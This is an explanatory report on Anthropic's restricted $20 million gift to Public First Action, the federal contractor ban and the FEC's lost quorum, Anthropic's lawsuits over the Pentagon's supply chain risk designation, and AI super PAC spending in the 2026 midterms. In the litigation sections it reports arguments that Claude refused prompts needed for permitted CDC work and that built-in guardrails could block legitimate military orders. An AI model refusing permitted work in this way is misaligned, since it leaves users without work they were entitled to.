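| Florida disaster response firm | $525,000 | $125,000 | 24% |
| Hamilton Company | $300,000 | $56,000 | 19% |
| MEI Services | $139,500 | $22,000 | 16% |

At the same rates, a penalty on $20 million would be $3 million to $5 million. This is only a rough guide, because the commission negotiates each settlement and none of these cases involved a contractor's gift this large.

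The Examiner used Hamilton's case to show how light the consequences can be. The company gave its $300,000 on about 6 November 2020, when it had contracts with both the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Campaign Legal Center complained, the super PAC refunded the money the following April, and the company agreed to pay $56,000 in March 2022. The commissioners had first split 3–3 on a version of the case with edits from the Democratic members' offices, then voted 6–0 for one with edits from a Republican member's office, according to the FEC's *MUR #7887*. They also dismissed the allegation that the super PAC had knowingly solicited a contractor, so it received no penalty.

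Other contractors have avoided punishment. Before it fined Marathon, the FEC had dismissed a comparable case against Arctic Slope, and Marathon asked unsuccessfully for the same treatment. Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Shrugs Off Illegal $250,000 Federal Contractor Contribution* criticised the commission for letting another illegal gift pass. In *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025), the Washington Examiner compared campaign finance and procurement records and identified several contractors, many of them large corporations, that may have broken the ban in 2025.

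Enforcement had nevertheless become more common for a time. Holland & Knight counted 17 credible cases that the FEC resolved over five years, 12 of them in 2022. The commission was still settling such cases in spring 2025, when it voted 4–0 to accept an agreement with Calspan Corporation and two individuals. It had found reason to believe that Calspan violated both the contractor ban and section 30122, which forbids giving money in someone else's name. This suggests that the agency will sometimes pursue a contractor that gives under another donor's name. The case is not a precedent for an unconditional gift to a real nonprofit that makes its own decisions.

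A fine may also be the lesser risk for a company that depends on government customers. *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line*, a legal commentary published by Bloomberg Government, argues that testing the limits of the ban creates "more risk than reward", partly because agencies and the public are sensitive about the integrity of contracting.

### A commission that could not act

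The FEC could not have penalised Anthropic in 2026. The commission has six seats and needs at least four members to open investigations, approve penalties or issue advisory opinions. It fell below four at the end of April 2025, after President Trump had removed one Democratic commissioner and two Republicans had resigned. Another Republican left that autumn, leaving two Democrats. On 6 April 2026, about a week before Transformer published the restriction, the agency told a federal court in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that it still had too few members. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) found the commission still idle a year after losing its quorum.

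Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February, but the Senate did not take up the nominations until after the midterm elections. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a committee approved them on 1 December. In a second article, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, Greenwood expected the full Senate to vote on the evening of 7 December and probably confirm both. By then, more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and roughly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

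The law remained in force while the commission lacked a quorum. Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the commission can enforce it once it has a quorum again. With a five-year time limit, a violation in February 2026 would be open to civil penalties until early 2031, so a company planning a donation could not rely on the lack of a quorum to avoid them.

Garrett also points out that losing a quorum does not affect criminal enforcement by the Justice Department. Prosecutors would need to show that a donor broke the law knowingly and wilfully, which is hard to prove when lawyers dispute whether the arrangement is legal. But by the spring Anthropic was in litigation with the administration, and an unrestricted gift would have given a hostile official a plausible reason to investigate. No such investigation is publicly known.

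No complaint to the FEC about Anthropic's donation has surfaced, although watchdogs were paying attention to AI money. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission, the two party-aligned super PACs in the Leading the Future network. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which concealed the companies that made the advertisements, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Campaign Legal Center had also brought the contractor complaints against Suffolk and Hamilton, and it was openly critical of Anthropic's political money. It had the experience and the motive to file a complaint against Anthropic if it thought it had a good case under the contractor ban.

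The lack of a known complaint is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, but the disclosure in April may have discouraged one. Someone could also have filed a complaint about the gift without publicising it. The FEC releases the documents in a case only after closing it, and without a quorum it could not vote to close any.

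## What was Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration?

The military work that probably made Anthropic a federal contractor also brought it into conflict with the government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon would not accept a supplier that set limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic challenged the presidential directive and the supply chain risk designations in two courts, which have reached opposite results.

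### A disagreement over contract terms

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin detailed the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mainly on undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

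These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From 4 December to 4 March Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

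Anthropic wanted to restrict Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. Amodei told Michael that the proposed restrictions came from knowledge of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

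The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a say in military decisions. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its contracts for AI services. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander who had to call a supplier during an operation could reasonably see this as a veto.

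A second incident added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive asked another software company about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon took this as questioning whether the use was proper. The executive's words are not public. Before the end of February, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

By then the argument was public. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 12 February, the day Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Press reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

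Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

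On 26 February Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide that access.

### The directive and the designations

The next afternoon Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said the government would not do business with it again. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase out Anthropic's products. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

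A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to gain veto power over the military's operational decisions. He said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their accounts.

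The same day, the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and others followed within days.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

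### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a global supply chain left military computer systems open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons, and command of military forces. The secretary must find a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise "subvert" it. He must also consult officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees. The statute does not authorise him to stop other agencies from using a company or to forbid contractors from dealing with it on unrelated business.

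The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply chain risk is similar, but its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of the older statute's "otherwise subvert". Hegseth used it to bar Anthropic from supplying the department, either directly or as a subcontractor. The statute generally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but Hegseth invoked an exception that allows a shortened procedure when there is an urgent national security interest.

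Challenges under the 2018 act must go to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation made under it in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with the presidential directive and Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

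### The position in mid-April

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out the directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, pending a final decision. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means. On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction.

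On 8 April a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the other case. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult", left them undecided, and weighed the potential harm to each side. The judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some losses it could never recover, but they considered its interests mainly financial and saw no proof that the dispute had silenced it. A suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" of critical technology during an active conflict. The panel therefore sided with the government, but it expedited the case and set oral argument for 19 May.

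The two orders had left Anthropic with part of its government business by the following week, when Transformer reported the restriction on its donation. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that defence contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts but could use Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies could also use Claude because the injunction had blocked the presidential directive.

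| Government action | What it prohibits | Mid-April 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive, 27 February | Any use of Anthropic's products by federal agencies | Injunction in force | Unlawful, according to Lin's August ruling |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Injunction in force | Unlawful, according to Lin's August ruling |
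| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Injunction in force | Unlawful, according to Lin's August ruling |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Supplying the Pentagon, directly or as a subcontractor | In effect | In effect after a 2–1 ruling; rehearing request pending at last report |

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that if all of these measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration.

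Amodei had sounded much calmer in public, writing on 5 March that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected because the designation covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. The D.C. Circuit quoted this against the company, along with evidence that the dispute had made Claude more popular with the public. But the two accounts are compatible, because Amodei was describing the formal designation, while the estimate of several billion dollars assumed that Anthropic would lose all business with federal agencies and defence contractors. In mid-April the company was suffering the smaller loss from the formal designation, while the injunction protected it from losing the rest of that business.

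Relations with the rest of the government were also improving. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials on its new Mythos model, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used the model to find and fix security flaws in software. On 17 April, Amodei held what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. News reports from around that time said the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, had started to deploy Mythos.

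### Could the Pentagon trust Anthropic?

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In his March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He argued that the military would then be relying on a black box controlled by "a hostile party". Anthropic responded with sworn statements that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also said that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new version before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this and shifted its argument to what Anthropic might build into future versions.

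That argument is harder to answer. James Harlow, the Justice Department's lawyer, presented it at a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) live-blogged for Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow said the military can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specifications, but it cannot inspect an advanced AI model that way. A developer could adopt a new policy position and build it into the next version as a guardrail, perhaps without telling the customer. Because the Pentagon needs the latest models, this risk returns with each update, and the Pentagon has to trust the developer to disclose what it has installed.

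Harlow said the Pentagon had lost that trust because Anthropic had refused to permit all lawful uses, one of its executives had questioned a military operation, and the company had taken the contract negotiations to the press. Amodei had also written an internal message that was hostile to the department's leaders, although it became public only after Hegseth had signed the designation. Harlow also cited a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts needed for permitted work. The agency was not using Claude Gov, and nobody accused Anthropic of malice, but the case showed that a guardrail can unintentionally block legitimate government work. Harlow argued that such a refusal during a military operation could endanger soldiers and civilians.

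Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that every advanced AI model is opaque and every developer has privileged access to its own, so neither fact could justify singling out Anthropic. He also argued that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything it wanted and then tampered with the model, instead of taking a public stand over two contract terms. This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic was an enemy, but a weaker one to the worry about guardrails, since a well-meaning company could also build a model that refuses an order.

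### Lin's ruling in August

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Most importantly, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She relied heavily on the officials' statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

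The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had existed for two years without raising security concerns. Nobody in the government had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's statement. The government's other conduct also seemed inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military, Michael had kept negotiating after calling the company an unacceptable threat, and the government was now discussing work with Mythos.

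The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts use when the state disciplines an employee or ends a contract over something the employee or contractor said. Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract by barring Anthropic from every agency and trying to stop private companies from dealing with it. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

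Her other findings were these:

- Anthropic's conduct did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers hidden sabotage and not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.
- Hegseth had not explained to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.
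- Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a security risk. Here Lin relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies.
- Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic, as the government itself conceded.

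Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not done enough to prove it, and she dismissed some claims against individual agencies. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticised the decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, the think tank that had appointed Public First's Chris Stewart to lead its AI team. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

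### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

The judges in Washington were divided at the May hearing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. Before the panel ruled, the Pentagon issued a decision on whether to reconsider the designation, and in June the court combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

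On 25 September the panel upheld the section 4713 designation two to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that a supply chain risk under the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. He read "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as to decline to allow. The statute therefore depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk if its product may refuse to do what the military asks, even if the supplier is loyal and open about what it is doing.

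Katsas then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed such a risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he relied mainly on cases where restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested, and on a disagreement between the company and the Pentagon over whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in a current overseas operation. Katsas held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. In his view, balancing the risks of the technology was up to the president and the defence secretary.

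Henderson read the same statute and legislative history and reached the opposite conclusion. She wrote that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception to carry out "intentionally subversive acts". Under the majority's definition, she warned, any contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA shares this concern and expects the ruling to make technology companies less certain about working with the military. CCIA's members have a commercial interest in the question, but many ordinary software licences do restrict what a customer may do with the product.

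The two courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin judged the designation together with a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, neither of which Hegseth or Trump could easily justify as protection for military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon business. The word "manipulate" in the 2018 act also allowed Katsas a broader reading than the older statute would have.

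These differences do not explain everything, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. Lin found that anger at Anthropic's public statements drove his decision, while Katsas found that the contract term did. Each explanation accounts for part of what happened. The Pentagon had wanted the "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts since January, so it would probably have stopped buying from Anthropic even if Amodei had kept quiet. But it could have ended the contract and hired another company, and Amodei had offered to ease the transition. Lin's explanation is more convincing for why the government went on to ban the company everywhere and denounce it in public, which the wish to protect military systems does not explain.

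### Developments since October

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same panel or before all its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which quotes the petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's definition gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also says that Hegseth justified skipping the normal notice with a single sentence about urgency, and that this gave an American company less protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations receive. On free speech, it cites the statements by Hegseth that had persuaded Lin. The Pentagon declined to comment.

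The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but Anthropic also has a dissent in its favour and a conflicting decision from another court.

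The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on the government's appeal. Both sides had asked it to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal concerns only the temporary injunction from March, which Lin's August decision has largely superseded. There is no public sign of a settlement or of a request to the Supreme Court.

Anthropic's business is in much the same position as it was in April. Mongan said at the July hearing that most agencies were still working with the company, two had paused their contracts, and he knew of none that had cancelled since the injunction. Harlow said that some agencies were letting their trials of Claude expire at the end of August, and that the Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

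## What could the restricted money still do in an election year?

Anthropic's $20 million could not go to campaigns for candidates, but Public First Action could still spend it on ads about AI policy, including ads that named politicians up for re-election. The gift could also help the network's election work indirectly, by raising the amount the nonprofit could lawfully spend on elections and by covering other expenses so that other donors' money could go to elections. Both effects depended on how much those donors gave.

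### The Gottheimer advertisement

In February 2026 Public First Action began an advertising campaign in northern New Jersey about Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman. Transformer quotes the campaign as saying "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Telecom Live's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz*, a reprint of a New York Times story, describes an opening that showed AI-generated women smiling on social media beside AI-generated headlines. The ad then asked viewers to tell Gottheimer to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams.

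This advertising was not election spending by the usual test in campaign finance law, because it told people to contact their congressman and did not tell them how to vote. It also ran well before New Jersey's June primary, so it avoided the rule on advertisements that merely mention a candidate. That rule applies in the 30 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election.

Tax law is less exact. According to Transformer, an advertisement like this would not necessarily count as political activity, since it does not directly tell viewers how to vote. Most of the content supports that view, because it concerned a particular bill and Gottheimer was an obvious person to lobby. In December 2025 he had become a founding co-chair of a House commission that would help write the Democrats' AI policy, according to his office's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial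 Intelligence* (2025).

The praise is harder to explain as lobbying. People can ask Gottheimer to oppose a bill without being told that New Jersey needs leaders like him, and he was up for re-election that November. A campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another nonprofit led by Carson, is easier to classify as lobbying. It asked constituents of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to call her and sign a petition against a ban on state AI laws, and Carson openly presented it as pressure on her.

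A larger campaign in July raised the same difficulty. Public First Action announced a $15 million project, starting with more than $7 million in advertising, that featured four Republicans: Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes it as support for lawmakers who had backed guardrails. In the summary of the same story, Baeza Garcia (2026) says the purpose was to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The first description sounds like help for politicians and the second like public education, but the same advertisements could do both. Cotton's and Moody's seats were on the ballot in November, while Hawley's was not.

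Anthropic's restriction could be stricter than the law here. An advertisement may fall outside every legal definition of election spending and still influence an election in the ordinary sense, by winning a congressman some votes. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's money paid for either campaign.

### Why a restricted gift can raise the limit on election spending

Election work may not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. According to Transformer, this is usually taken to mean that it must make up less than 50% of the organisation's spending. The same limit applies to a pro-Trump nonprofit, led by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, that planned to spend $100 million.

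Because the limit is a share of total spending, it rises when the total does. Suppose a group raises and spends $30 million, all from donors who set no conditions. It may spend just under $15 million on elections. A company then gives it another $20 million on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. If the group spends that as well, its total is $50 million and its limit is just under $25 million. The group can now spend $10 million more of its other donors' money on elections, even though none of the company's money goes to a campaign.

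In general, let U be the group's unrestricted money and R its restricted money, and assume that it spends both in full. The ceiling on its election spending is then

min(U, (U + R)/2).

The tax rule limits the group's election spending to just under (U + R)/2. The group also cannot spend more than U on elections, because restricted money cannot be used for them. Without the restricted gift the ceiling would be U/2, so the gift raises it by half of U or half of R, whichever is smaller. Each restricted dollar adds 50 cents to the ceiling until R equals U, and further restricted dollars add nothing. The figures below are all invented.

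| Unrestricted money | Restricted money | Ceiling on election spending | Increase due to the restricted gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | None | $15 million | None |
| $30 million | $20 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| $30 million | $60 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| $5 million | $20 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| None | $20 million | None | None |

The last two rows matter most for the question Transformer asked in April. If Public First Action had few other donors, Anthropic's gift would have done very little for its election work.

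The law is also less precise than the formula. Half is only the customary limit, and Transformer thought that Public First Action might have to stay well below it. If a cautious lawyer set the limit at 40%, the company's gift in the example would raise the dollar limit from $12 million to $20 million. The gift raises the limit only as the group spends it.

Donors can also avoid the limit by giving directly to a super PAC, but the super PAC would name them in its reports. The higher limit is therefore mainly useful to groups whose donors want to fund election work anonymously.

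### Replacing other donors' money

A restricted gift can let a group spend more on elections even if the group is far below its limit. Suppose the invented group had planned to spend $20 million of its $30 million on education and $10 million on elections. The company's $20 million can now pay for the education, which frees $20 million from other donors. The group could then raise its election spending from $10 million to just under $25 million without reaching the limit.

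Adding this gain to the one from the higher limit can count the same money twice. A group at its limit with $30 million has to spend about $15 million on education. With the company's $20 million, it needs to spend only about $5 million of its own money on education. The $10 million it saves is the same $10 million by which the limit rose.

Anthropic's gift frees other money for election campaigns only if Public First Action would have paid for the education anyway. Even then, other donors may have attached conditions to their gifts, or may give less once they see that a large company is paying. To show that Anthropic's money indirectly funded campaigns, a critic would need to know what the group had planned to spend on education without it, and the group has not published a budget.

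Transformer suggested that the gift also drew attention to Public First Action, which could attract donors with similar worries about AI and reassure politicians who wanted stronger rules. A restricted donation can have these effects just as well as an unrestricted one, at least while people believe the money can be spent on campaigns.

### What the two networks raised and spent

In mid-April the network looked weak, with $3.48 million in disclosed spending and a single $50,000 transfer from Public First Action. Leading the Future had disclosed $50 million in donations, and by early May its two party arms had spent over $10 million, according to the complaint covered by Bloomberg Government. With Anthropic's money barred from elections, Transformer wrote that the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Carson had always conceded having a fraction of his rival's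 money, but he argued that he needed less because the public agreed with him.

On 30 June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its original $20 million, so other donors had supplied at least $60 million. The organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PAC spending against candidates who favour AI regulation. The surge came more than two months after the restriction became public, so the disclosure evidently did not deter donors.

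Most of these donors remain anonymous. Carson told CNBC that they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Leading the Future depends on fewer people, and its largest gifts are public. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million by the election. That was double what each had given by the end of 2025.

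| | Public First network | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Election spending disclosed in spring | $3.48 million (mid-April) | Over $10 million (early May) |
| Election spending to the end of June | $20 million | Over $24 million |
| Total raised, by its own account | Over $80 million (30 June) | $125 million (end of 2025) |
| Record in primaries by early July | 11 races, with one loss | 28 candidates backed: 25 won, one lost, two still to vote |

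*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The total includes smaller groups as well as the two networks, but excludes state races, where super PACs on both sides also spent heavily (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

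Public First's total spending on federal races has to be estimated, and was probably between $20 million and $30 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by the Intercept, calculates from federal filings that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. At least $24 million of this came from Leading the Future, which leaves at most about $27 million for Public First. Two Public First purchases in races that were competitive in November, in Colorado and Florida, add about $1.5 million. Leading the Future spent at least $34 million, including the roughly $10 million that *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports for the general election.

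By a rough estimate, Public First Action could probably have paid for its federal campaigns without Anthropic's money, provided it spent at least as much on education. This assumes the usual reading of the tax rule, that all of the $80 million was in the nonprofit, and that only Anthropic had set conditions. The ceiling on election spending would then have been $30 million without Anthropic's $20 million and $40 million with it. The second gift in July would have raised it to $50 million. The network's federal election spending was apparently below $30 million, and some of that came from people who gave directly to the super PACs.

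The margin is small, however. At a more cautious limit of 40%, the ceiling without Anthropic would have been $24 million, which might have been too low. Work on state elections also counts towards the limit, and the $80 million may include money that donors gave directly to the super PACs. The gift seems more likely to have helped through substitution. The nonprofit ran large policy campaigns, including the $15 million project in July, and every dollar Anthropic paid towards them was a dollar other donors did not have to pay.

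### New York's 12th district

Public First spent most of its early money on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running to succeed Jerry Nadler in Manhattan. Leading the Future had made Bores its first target in November 2025. He was not close to being the front-runner then, and *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described the attack as "a nice boost" for his campaign. On the eve of the primary, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued that the crypto industry's method of frightening politicians with a huge fund did not work for AI.

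Bores lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, 35.0% to 39.1%, according to the Associated Press count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. More than $40 million in outside money went into the race, which Sataua calls the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of this against Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's spending for him at roughly $13 million, which is consistent with Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks. Sataua puts it at about $15 million. AInauten's higher figure of $19.26 million covers all the pro-Bores committees with ties to Anthropic, which may include some outside the Public First network. By the NOTUS estimate, spending for Bores made up about two thirds of the network's election spending through the end of June.

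Anthropic's money could not buy advertisements that attacked or praised a candidate instead of asking viewers to call a congressman about a bill. Fortune (2026) described a commercial break during a televised debate in which three of the five advertisements were about Bores. In the first, Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Another used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC designed to destroy him, and the third praised him as a champion of the working class.

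Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the group probably gained less influence over policy than it wanted. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, Stan notes. He had worked for Nadler, who chose him as his successor, and that may have helped him more than the attacks on Bores did. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against treating the result as proof that the industry's money worked or that future candidates would avoid AI. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

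It was still a bad result for Public First. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that supporters of regulation had wanted to say they elected a champion of their cause. In an article republished by Encode, an advocacy group, he accused Carson of spinning an embarrassing loss. Carson replied that he was eager for another expensive fight with Leading the Future. Kovacevich's industry has a stake in the question, but he is right that $13 million is a lot to spend on raising awareness.

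### Was the network a paper tiger?

Transformer was right that Anthropic's money could not pay for campaigns, and in April there was little sign of money from anyone else. But it underestimated the other donors. By the end of June the network had spent $20 million on elections, compared with Leading the Future's $24 million, and in New York it had outspent Leading the Future by at least $5 million. That spending makes the network a credible rival, even if much of its money comes from anonymous donors.

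The New York result also doesn't support Carson's argument that public opinion would let the network win with less money. The network outspent its opponents there, in its most important race, and lost. It also lost in Florida's 25th district, where Defending Our Values spent $857,426 on the Republican Scott Singer, Sataua found, while Think Big spent about $260,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won.

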